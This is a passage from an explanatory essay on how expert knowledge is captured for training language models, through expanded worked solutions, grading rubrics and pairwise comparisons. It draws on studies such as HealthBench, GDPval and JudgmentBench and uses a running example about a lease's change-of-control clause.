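| IMO-AnswerBench (400 olympiad problems) | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| BeyondAIME (100 problems) | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
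| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

The model could reach more solutions than before, but was no better at solving a problem on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 problems with checkable answers had the opposite effect on the AIME test, raising the score for one attempt to 12.0 per cent and lowering the score for 128 attempts to 41.7 per cent.

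Most of the gain seems to come from expanding the solutions. On BeyondAIME, the untrained model solved 41 of the 100 problems within 128 attempts, the model trained only toward the teacher solved 44, and the model trained with the negative reference as well solved 46. A difference of two problems is too small to prove much, although Mendes and colleagues also found that the full loss did better than plain imitation of the expanded solutions on all three tests. After training on the proofs, reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did about as well as before while using half as many tokens.

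The method needs a model that can already follow the expert's solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model at mathematics, did not improve on BeyondAIME. Results were also poor in medicine, where Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,529 examples from HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The teacher saw both an expert answer and the rubric for grading it, but the overall score on the harder questions stayed at 0.16. The trained model's answers took more account of the patient's context but followed instructions less well.

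### Are the filled-in steps still the expert's?

There is good evidence that the expert contributes something the model could not produce alone. When Mendes and colleagues gave the model only the final answer and trained it on justifications it wrote itself, it performed worse than with no training. Simonds and Lau found that models prompted to reflect on their work, without human examples, mostly only appeared to check it. When they trained a fine-tuned model on further solutions it had generated, its accuracy rose, but it used strategies such as solving a smaller version of the problem only if the human examples had shown them.

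So the expert outlines the solution, and the model fills in the steps. In mathematics this is mostly harmless. If an expanded proof correctly explains why an angle is acute, it matters little whether the expert would have explained it the same way.

A model has more room to go wrong in law, because different reasons can lead to the same advice, as they did for Lind and Okafor. If a model expanded Lind's answer, it might fill the gap with Okafor's assumption that a board majority always means control. The result would look like a fuller record of Lind's judgment but contain a mistake that Lind had avoided. The negative reference might not catch the mistake, because it discourages unexplained jumps and this one comes with an explanation.

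Having experts think aloud avoids leading them, and it records the false starts that a finished answer leaves out. But it takes more of their time, and it cannot capture steps they no longer notice. An interviewer can recover some of those steps by asking what the lawyer looked at and what would have changed the advice, especially by asking several lawyers the same questions and comparing their answers. Warning experts that they skip steps is unlikely to be enough, since Hinds's techniques helped so little.

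Hinds's finding about people with intermediate skill suggests another check. A junior lawyer could mark each place where the reasoning in the senior lawyer's answer was hard to follow, and the senior lawyer could fill in those places. This assumes that people who predict a beginner's difficulties well are also good at spotting gaps in a text, which Hinds did not test.

Having a model fill in the missing steps takes the least expert time, and it produces text in a form the model can learn from. The expert can then read the expanded version and delete whatever is wrong, which is easier than writing the steps. Lind, for example, would probably notice and delete a sentence saying that a board majority always means control.

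## What a grading rubric states and what it cannot

An expert who writes a rubric has to say how much each part of an answer matters, which a worked solution leaves out. The expert can still forget to list something, and a rubric also requires a way to combine separate judgments into one score.

### Criteria, weights and penalties

Orrin, the founder's company, also rents its server rooms from a landlord called Varley. The lease says that Orrin must get Varley's written consent before control of the company changes, and must ask for it at least sixty days ahead. The founder wants to know whether the share sale affects the lease. A lawyer writes this rubric for scoring the answers:

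| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the change-of-control clause in the lease | +5 |
| Quotes the requirement for written consent | +3 |
| States the sixty-day deadline | +2 |
| Cites a provision that is not in the lease | −4 |

A negative weight is a penalty, so an answer "meets" the last criterion by making the mistake. A rubric also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the separate judgments into a score. The usual rule is to add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divide by the most points it could earn:

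$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, z_j(y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j(y)$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The positive weights in the lawyer's rubric add up to 10.

Draft A identifies the clause and states the deadline but doesn't quote the consent requirement, so it earns 5 + 2 = 7 points out of 10. Draft B does all three, but it also warns the founder about a clause that lets Varley double the rent. The lease contains no such clause, so Draft B earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 6.

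Draft A wins only because the penalty for inventing a clause is larger than the reward for quoting the real one. With a penalty of 2, draft B would have won 8 points to 7. By choosing the penalty, the lawyer decided how much an accurate quotation makes up for an invented clause, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Addition lets an answer make up for any fault by doing well elsewhere. Few lawyers would accept that for an invented clause. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, contrasts addition with a conjunctive rule, under which a piece of work must reach a minimum on every criterion. He suspects that experienced assessors judge partly in this way without realising it. The choice of rule changes the result for the two drafts:

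| Scoring rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weights | 7 | 6 |
| Full marks if every requirement holds and nothing is invented, otherwise zero | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for any invention, otherwise add the weights | 7 | 0 |

The all-must-hold rule in the second row gives draft A the same score as a blank page, so a model in training would learn nothing from the difference between them. The rule in the last row scores them differently, and under that rule good quotation cannot make up for an invention.

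Adding up weights also ignores connections between criteria. A draft that quotes the consent requirement and the deadline, but says they come from the Brackley agreement, earns 5 points, the same as a draft that only finds the right clause. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that a weighted sum gives false credit when one criterion makes sense only if another holds.

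### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench is a large example of expert-written rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria have positive or negative weights, which a program adds up and normalises, much as in the formula above.

Most of these criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether an answer met one of the 34. They also had three language models classify the requirements in these criteria as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, about 70 per cent were normative, meaning roughly that they concern what a good answer ought to do rather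 than whether something is true. The models agreed only moderately, so this figure is approximate, but it suggests that deciding whether an answer meets a criterion can itself take expert judgment. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases.

Zheng and colleagues chose a simpler design for ClinConsensus, their set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Every case has exactly 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria and no penalties. In a trial batch, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the grading over minor details. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can't show that some errors are more dangerous than others.

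Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 of the cases and other physicians grade them, to find out how many criteria a reasonable answer meets. The answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten, and one twenty-first of full credit for the tenth criterion and for each one after it. An answer that meets twenty scores about 52 per cent. This is stricter than adding up the criteria met, but any ten are enough to earn some credit, so an answer can pass the threshold without the most important safety warning.

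The physicians in the study met 34 per cent of the criteria, while the 11 language models met between 40 and 52 per cent. The physicians' low scores are a reason for caution about what a long list of criteria measures. Physicians may have left out points they thought too obvious to write, or the lists may include more than a good answer needs. The gap doesn't show that the models gave better advice, because different graders scored the two groups and a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

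### The argument that quality can be decomposed

Scoring answers by rubric makes sense if something like the following argument is sound:

1. An answer is good because it has certain properties, such as identifying the right clause, and lacks certain faults.
2. An expert can list the properties and faults that matter before seeing the answers.
3. A grader can check each of them separately, without first deciding how good the whole answer is.
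4. A fixed rule, such as a weighted sum, can combine the results.
5. The resulting score therefore measures how good the answer is.

Chen and colleagues include much of this in their definition of a rubric, which requires criteria to be put into words, organised, independent of one another and designed so that different graders can check them and agree. Benchmark builders try to write criteria of this kind. Under the rules for *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance, each item must cover one requirement, name the specific content to check for, and be clearly true or false of any answer. Experts edit drafts written by language models, then label each item essential, important or optional and weight it from 1 to 10.

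The builders also choose tasks for which such criteria are possible. ByteDance's team dropped prompts that relied on subjective preference. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) includes only tasks that allowed a well-defined rubric. Results on these collections therefore provide little evidence about how rubrics would work for the professional tasks that the builders left out.

Sadler accepts that good work is good because of its properties, and points out that any explanation of a grade refers to criteria. But he denies that a grader can start from the criteria and derive the grade. A lawyer who prefers one draft can explain the preference by citing its clear structure and its command of the lease, but scoring the drafts on structure and command might not have produced that preference.

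A rubric includes only a sample of the criteria that might matter. Sadler collected more than 50 criteria from published lists for marking written work, while a typical rubric has between 6 and 12, so any one rubric omits most of them. Citing Polanyi, he adds that some qualities can't be put into words at all. Criteria that look distinct on paper also overlap in use. A marker who has already scored an essay for structure, argument and evidence may have nothing left to assess under "coherence". Criteria can also interact, so that two qualities together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate scores. A weighted sum ignores these interactions, though six criteria have 15 possible pairs and 42 larger combinations.

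Sadler developed these points through conversations with university teachers and did not measure how often the problems occur. He wrote about general criteria for essays and projects, where students may answer in very different ways. A rubric for one question about one lease can cover many more of the likely answers, and a grader can check "states the sixty-day deadline" far more reliably than "coherence". His objections about weights and interactions apply to both kinds of rubric.

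### How people use criteria when they mark

Experts who have a rubric may not use it the way it was designed to be used. For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud while each marked two pieces of written work. None of them gave marks for separate elements and added them up. Almost all judged the work as a whole, usually by placing it in a grade band. Some then used the written criteria to settle or justify the exact mark. Bloxham and colleagues don't accuse the lecturers of cynicism, since many seemed to use the criteria to refine a hunch. Four had no written criteria to hand, and another two had them but did not use them to decide the grade. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, mostly from teacher education and the humanities.

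Some markers grade partly on private criteria that are not in the published rubric. One of the 12 lecturers said a student would still get some credit for a passage on a topic "not in the criteria". Another thought the published description of a good grade set too low a standard. Bloxham and colleagues found few open departures like these, but markers would not mention private criteria they weren't aware of using.

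Sadler describes how many markers, when the rubric total disagrees with their overall impression, trust the impression and adjust the separate scores until the total matches it. If a lawyer finds draft A pompous but the rubric has no criterion for pomposity, the lawyer might mark it down for not stating the deadline clearly enough. The total would then be closer to the lawyer's real opinion, but the record would contain a false judgment about the deadline. A model trained on that record could learn the wrong lesson about deadlines and nothing about tone.

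The same thing can happen unintentionally. Sadler uses the term halo effect for cases where a marker's knowledge of a student, such as how hard the student works, influences the grade. He doubts that judgments on single criteria are free of such biases. If a lawyer's good first impression of a draft makes every judgment more generous, all four scores on the rubric reflect that one impression. Zheng and colleagues partly guard against this by giving their grader one criterion at a time, although it still reads the whole answer.

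### An excellent answer that nobody foresaw

Draft C tells the founder that the sale is due to complete in forty days, so it is too late to give Varley sixty days' notice. It suggests that the fund buy its shares on schedule but gain the right to appoint its third director only after Varley consents. The lawyer had not thought of this and considers it the best answer so far. But draft C summarises the consent requirement without quoting it, so it earns 7 points, the same as draft A.

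Adding the quotation would bring draft C up to 10 points, only enough to tie with a competent answer that failed to notice the missed deadline. Chen and colleagues report this as a general weakness of yes-or-no criteria, which separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good answers from excellent ones.

The survey also cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that, for any fixed and finite list of criteria, some standard of quality is uncorrelated with the scores. That standard may be one that no lawyer holds, so the proof is only a limited objection to rubrics. It is a good reason not to use one list for every task, but it has little bearing on a rubric for a single question.

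University markers have told students which criteria will count, so they can't reward an unforeseen quality without breaking a promise. A developer has made no such promise to a model, so the lawyer can add a criterion worth 4 points for dealing with the missed deadline and score all the drafts again. But someone has to read draft C to see that the criterion is needed, and no lawyer reads most of the answers a model writes in training. The lawyer could instead add a criterion for overall quality. Sadler objects that this counts the same merits twice, and it would also leave the hardest part of the judgment to the grader.

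### Criteria that conflict

If the lawyer had listed the four criteria without weights, the rubric would not determine which draft should win. Draft A is better in one respect, because it invents nothing, and draft B is better in another, because it quotes the consent requirement.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an exact test for this situation. Let $x_j$ be 1 if draft A does better on criterion $j$, −1 if draft B does better, and 0 if they are equal. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of all weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric makes draft A the winner only if

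$$\sum_j w_j x_j > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

and makes draft B the winner only if the sum is negative for every weighting. For the two lease drafts, the sum is the weight on avoiding inventions minus the weight on quoting the requirement. Without stated weights it can be positive or negative. The lawyer's original weights settle it, since 4 − 3 = 1, which is the one point by which draft A won.

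Pan and colleagues tested whether language models leave a pair of answers undecided when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. They generated simple tasks, such as arithmetic problems, with pairs of answers whose results on five criteria they knew for certain. They gave those results to six openly available models, told them to call a pair undecided if each answer had some advantage, and banned majority voting. All six models judged the clear cases correctly, but they named a winner in between 9 and 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicting pairs. Of these choices, 577 stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and all 577 favoured the answer that won on more criteria, as majority voting would.

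Models that reasoned at length before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, so better reasoning helps a model follow a rule it has, but it can't supply a trade-off that the expert never stated. GPT-6.1-sol, a more advanced model that read the answers themselves, never named a winner in a conflict when it had the explicit rule. When the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it mentioned no assumption. Its choices may have been sensible, but a model trained with them as rewards would learn a trade-off that no expert had chosen.

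Pan and colleagues recommend that the expert state the missing trade-off between criteria, even if only as limits on their weights. They tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two answers on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. When one answer was better on some criteria and worse on none, people chose it overall more than 99 per cent of the time, excluding overall ties. Limiting each criterion to at most twice the weight of any other settled 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons, about 4 per cent of them against the person's choice.

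The HUMAINE results are some evidence that judgments on separate criteria add up to an overall one. But the same person made both kinds of judgment, so a halo effect may have made them agree.

### Judgments that others can check

Judging without a rubric also has faults, and Sadler, who thinks overall judgment deserves another look, lists several. Markers get tired or bored, become more lenient or severe as they go, and may mark a middling piece too low after reading several excellent ones. Writing down criteria lets other people see the standard and correct it, though it doesn't cure these faults.

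A colleague who reads the lease rubric could object that 4 points is too small a penalty for inventing a clause. Raising the penalty to 10 would reduce draft B's score to zero. A grader has already recorded which criteria each draft met, so rescoring takes only arithmetic.

At ByteDance, a second expert in the same field routinely reviews every criterion and weight and sends faulty ones back, and senior experts spot-check about 30 per cent of the tasks. The work is slow. Ruan and colleagues report that one rubric for summarising legal cases took more than ten hours of expert effort.

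Reviewers find a wrong weight more easily than a missing criterion, because a missing criterion leaves nothing on the page to object to. Sadler's test of whether a list is sufficient suggests finding the gaps by looking for outstanding work that doesn't do well on every criterion, and for work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. Draft C is an example of the first, and a developer could find more by asking lawyers which drafts they would send to the founder and comparing their choices with the scores. Each mismatch is a reason to ask the lawyer what the rubric missed. Sometimes the answer becomes a new criterion, as it did with the missed deadline, and sometimes the lawyer can't suggest anything to add.

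## What a choice between two answers reveals

When a developer asks lawyers which of two drafts they would send to the founder, each reply is a pairwise comparison. Unlike a score, a comparison doesn't place either draft on a scale. If Lind marks strictly and Okafor marks generously, a 6 from Lind may mean the same as an 8 from Okafor. That difference in strictness doesn't matter when each of them picks a draft.

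Raters sometimes also record how much better the winner is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models, which had no middle option, so people had to pick one answer. Other scales let people rate the answers as about the same. Most developers then reduce the replies to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the training data doesn't distinguish a narrow win from an easy one.

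### Turning choices into a scale

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the method in 1927. As Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, he thought comparisons could measure the perceived quality of things like handwriting and children's drawings. The simplest version of his model assumes that people judge by comparing whole objects, that each judge's leniency cancels out, and that one judgment does not influence the next.

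Thurstone's model used the normal distribution, or bell curve. In 1952, Bradley and Terry published the version that reward models now use. If drafts A and B have qualities $a$ and $b$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A draft's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Two equal drafts each have a 50 per cent chance. A draft one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and a draft two points ahead wins 88 per cent.

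Suppose four lawyers compare the three drafts about Varley's lease. Draft B contains an invented clause, and draft C covers the missed deadline.

| Pair | Votes | Winner's share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against A | 3 to 1 | 75% | 81% |
| A against B | 3 to 1 | 75% | 81% |
| C against B | 4 to 0 | 100% | 94% |

To fit the model, a program adjusts the three numbers until each draft's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 7 for C, 4 for A and 1 for B. The result is 1.42 for C, 0 for A and −1.42 for B. The other eight votes keep the gap between C and B finite. With the unanimous vote alone, it would be infinite, because any finite gap gives B some chance of winning.

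Drafts A and C each scored seven points on the rubric, but C came out clearly ahead in the pairwise comparisons, without anyone having to write a criterion for noticing a missed deadline.

The model can also estimate the result of a comparison that nobody made. If the lawyers had never compared B with C, the odds of 3 to 1 for C over A and 3 to 1 for A over B would multiply to 9 to 1 for C over B. So judges do not have to compare every pair, which would be impractical with more than a few dozen answers.

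### Comparative judgment in schools

The largest body of evidence on expert comparisons comes from education, where researchers call the method comparative judgment. Alastair Pollitt suggested in 2004 that it could replace exam marking. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), he argues that it brings back judging whole pieces of work, which assessors presumably relied on before marking became common about two centuries ago.

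Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays in pairs. There are 158,766 possible pairs, but each judge made only about 150 comparisons, so each essay was compared roughly 12 times. After three rounds, the software began to match essays with similar estimated scores, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97, meaning that an estimated 97% of the variation in scores came from real differences between essays and the rest from error.

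The reliability reported for adaptive comparative judgment is probably too high. The method pairs essays that have similar scores so far. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this pairing inflates the reported reliability, which can exceed 0.8 even when the judgments are random. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, examined two sets of comparisons of the same 150 English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random pairs, but the scores from the random pairs predicted the students' results in other English assessments slightly better.

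Studies that avoid adaptive matching give a better idea of how many comparisons are needed. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, while 0.90 takes 26 to 37. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets and colleagues, 2022) used simulations and recommended 41.

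Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. The median reliability was 0.91 on the usual measure. When they split the judges into two random groups and compared the groups' scores, the median correlation was 0.79, which somewhat understates the reliability of the full set because each group had only half the data. Ranking 100 drafts with 14 comparisons per draft would take 700 comparisons, since each comparison covers two drafts.

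### From choices to a reward model

In a school assessment, each essay has its own number, and the numbers are no help with an essay that nobody compared. A reward model can score such an essay because it calculates the number from the text. To train it, a program minimises the following loss for each comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_w)-r(x,\,y_l)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_w$ is the answer the expert chose, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the expert's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the program makes a larger correction.

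The reward model's training data records which answer people chose but not their reasons, so the model learns whatever features of the text help predict the choices. According to Lambert, its single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, among other things. The psychology and culture of the people choosing also affect the score, as does the form they filled in.

A single score per answer cannot represent circular preferences. A lawyer might prefer a cautious draft to a short one, the short one to an imaginative one, and the imaginative one to the cautious one. Any three different scores would contradict at least one of these choices, and the best fit gives all three drafts the same score. Lambert says people's preferences can be circular when the options are complex, and that they also change over time and with how the question is framed.

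### The case for tacit knowledge

The main argument for using comparisons to record expert judgment is that they can include what an expert is unable to write down:

1. Experts recognise more about the quality of an answer than they can state.
2. Choosing between two answers does not require them to state anything.
3. Their choices can therefore depend on knowledge that would be missing from any rubric they wrote.
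4. A model fitted to many choices can recover what drove them.
5. Comparisons can therefore pass tacit knowledge to a model.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that comparisons of legal work may preserve qualities such as strategic judgment and persuasive force.

Experts recognise things they cannot state, but they can also respond to irrelevant things without noticing. Benton and Gallacher cite an earlier study in which judges watched videos of people taking a test of spoken English. The candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities influenced the judges to some extent. A model fitted to the judges' choices would learn their biases along with their knowledge of English.

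In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) found a similar problem in law. Nine legal examiners compared 107 exam papers from two third-year courses at a Norwegian university, with a reliability of 0.85 for one course and 0.89 for the other. Course coordinators turned the rankings into grades, and the researchers compared these with the original marks. One tax law paper with a very clear structure rose from a C to an A, but two expert reviewers thought its legal reasoning was superficial and placed it at a weak C and a strong D. Of the 25 papers that fell by one grade, a reviewer rated 17 as hard to read and none as easy.

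Some examiners rushed. On one course, two of them typically took less than 25 seconds to compare two papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words each. But haste may not explain all the disagreements with the original marks. Most of the largest came from the tax law course, where examiners had to write a short justification for each choice and generally took much longer. The examiners' high reliability does not show that they judged well, since people who all favour readable papers will agree with one another.

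Comparisons are not always more vulnerable to such cues than marking is. Benton and Gallacher found the same relationship between length and score when judges compared essays as in ordinary marking. Those judges had experience of marking that exam, and the essays were only about 500 words long.

Comparisons may also succeed for a simpler reason than tacit knowledge. Choosing is easy, so judges can make many choices, and averaging many judgments reduces error. Benton and Gallacher tested this with marks that 17 examiners had already given to all 150 essays. For each pair that judges had compared, they took one examiner's marks and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores from these artificial comparisons predicted the students' other English results about as well as scores from the real ones. The benefit apparently came from many judgments and a good statistical model,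 not from putting two essays side by side.

This result undermines the claim that comparing brings out knowledge that marking misses, at least for short school essays. The comparisons may still have captured tacit knowledge, since the marks may have captured it too. The lecturers Bloxham and colleagues recorded mostly judged the whole piece before turning to the criteria, and these examiners may have done the same.

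### The same choice for opposite reasons

The claim that a model can recover what drove the choices is the weakest part of the argument, because different reasons can produce the same choice. Lind and Okafor compare two more drafts about the lease:

> **Draft D.** Varley could end the lease if you complete without its consent, and moving the servers would take about three months.

> **Draft E.** The sale may raise some issues under the lease.

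Lind and Okafor both choose D. Lind thinks the sale should go ahead on schedule, and expects a sentence in D to reassure the founder that the risk is definite and limited. Okafor thinks the sale should wait, and expects the same sentence to alarm the founder into waiting. The reward model receives two votes for D, which look like strong agreement.

The lawyers then compare a draft that advises completing on schedule with one that advises waiting for Varley's consent. Lind picks the first and Okafor picks the second. Nobody could have predicted this from their votes for D. Because the new votes cancel out, the best fit gives the two drafts equal scores, although neither lawyer thinks they are equally good. If a third lawyer sided with Okafor, the second draft would score higher, and Lind's vote would only narrow the gap.

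More comparisons help if the pairs separate the possible reasons for a preference. In Lambert's example, a developer has a model answer a request with and without an instruction to use only lower-case letters, and then prefers the answer that obeys it. A developer could similarly give Lind and Okafor drafts about the lease that differ only in whether they advise waiting. But someone has to name the feature to vary, which is possible for delay and much harder for a quality that the lawyers recognise but cannot describe.

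A choice may not reflect the expert's own opinion. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer. For example, a lawyer might pick the draft that the firm's partners would approve, and a reward model would treat the partners' standard as the lawyer's own.

### A choice between two bad drafts

Suppose a lawyer compares two drafts that both wrongly tell the founder that the lease is unaffected because the founder is keeping 60 per cent of the shares. The lawyer chooses the better-written one, and the record is the same as it would be for a choice between two excellent drafts. Bradley–Terry scores don't distinguish the two cases either, because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores, which stay the same if 100 is added to every score.

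If most of a model's answers to a question share a mistake, comparisons between them mainly teach the reward model which wrong answers are well written. Reinforcement learning would then make the policy better at writing polished wrong answers. To prevent this, a developer could include a correct answer among the drafts, or also ask the lawyer whether the chosen draft is good enough to send. Lambert notes that developers often keep ratings of single answers alongside the comparisons, although they seldom train on them.

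Adding a standard to the law exam rankings afterwards took a lot of work. The tax law coordinator spent nearly ten hours deciding where in the ranking each grade should begin, which meant rereading papers near the possible boundaries. The results depended heavily on those decisions. Moving every boundary two places higher or lower made the comparisons appear either to lower more grades than they raised, by 25 percentage points, or to raise more than they lowered, by 6.

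### Professionals comparing professional work

GDPval, a test OpenAI built from real professional tasks, is the best-known large use of expert comparisons in AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a human expert.

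Each comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with a few minutes for a pair of school essays. Comparing a model's work with a human expert's provided a fixed reference point that comparing two models' answers would lack. A model that wins half the time is about as good as a working professional, but a client might not be satisfied with the work of either.

Claude Opus 4.1 was the strongest model in the 2025 results. Graders judged its work better than or as good as the human's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Developers have since released much stronger models. The graders may not have been fully blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

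Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71 per cent of the time. We would expect this rate if each expert independently chose the stronger piece 82 per cent of the time and there were no ties. The disagreement could come from chance errors or from lasting differences in what the experts value. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader to choose as the professionals did, and it agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. They still recommend human comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

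The win rates do not show why a model won or lost. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy, but a single rate combines both qualities. To find out why models lost, Patwardhan and colleagues had to sort through the graders' written reasons for their choices. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other leading models lost most often because they failed to follow instructions.

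GDPval also provides little evidence of how well comparisons capture tacit knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on it or involve talking to other people, and they put the full context of each task into the request. A lawyer grading one of these tasks can still recognise good drafting without being able to explain it. But the request already includes information that a lawyer would otherwise have to find out, such as that the fund will appoint three directors.

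## Studies in which the same experts both score and compare

To find out whether experts judge better by scoring answers or by comparing them, researchers need a way to know which judgments were right. They can easily measure agreement among the experts, but experts can agree on a mistake. Outside evidence, such as the other English results that Benton and Gallacher used, is hard to find for legal advice, and the outcome of a case is a poor substitute because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Researchers can also produce answers meant to differ in quality and see which method ranks them in the intended order.

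### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

Yang and colleagues took this approach in JudgmentBench, a joint project of Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. They chose 30 tasks from Harvey's private collection, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. One task, close to the founder's problem, is to identify which provisions of a services agreement a change of control would trigger. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria and deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

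Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, which the researchers called excellent, good and intermediate. Its prompt asked for the same level on all six of these qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. The researchers kept the differences between levels small so that comparing answers would not be too easy. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare answers, it chose excellent over good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good over intermediate in 67.

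Fifty-one practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the answers. Eleven came from two large American firms and 40 through Snorkel AI. Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between the two methods. On one task they scored three answers, one from each level, against the rubric, and on the next they compared three answers in pairs and had to pick a winner each time. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

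The scores and choices come from the same group of lawyers, but no lawyer used both methods on the same task. The study therefore can't show whether a lawyer who scored three drafts would have ranked them differently by comparing them.

### Two ways to measure the result

Yang and colleagues first combined all the judgments on each task. They averaged the rubric scores for each level, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. Each method then gave an order for the three levels, which they checked against the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation:

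$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels and $d$ is how many places a level is from its intended position. With three levels and no ties, the result is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order. Random orders average 0. Across the 30 tasks, the comparisons averaged 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150.

The other measure, the win rate, is the share of individual judgments in which a lawyer picked the higher-level answer of a pair or gave it more points, with equal scores counting as half.

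| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 93% | 60% | 50% |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 83% | 53% | 50% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% | 50% |

The gap looks much larger in the rank correlations than in single judgments, because combining judgments magnifies a small advantage. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If every lawyer independently picks the better draft 67 per cent of the time, a majority of 17 lawyers picks it about 93 per cent of the time. For single judgments, the difference was 12.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6. A developer who can collect only one judgment per pair of drafts should expect a benefit of about that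 size.

### Better drafts were also longer

The higher-level draft was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, and a typical excellent draft was about twice as long as the intermediate draft for the same task. Length may have influenced the lawyers, but they weren't just picking the longer draft, or they would have chosen the higher-level draft 99.3 per cent of the time instead of 66.9.

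To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent draft in each pair and had the model rewrite the intermediate one to be longer than the excellent draft by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate draft would have about 1,500. The lawyers had chosen the excellent draft in 70.3 per cent of these pairs the first time, but now chose it in only 43.7 per cent. They preferred the longer draft more often than not, even though the prompt had asked for lower quality.

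The researchers estimated the part played by length with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

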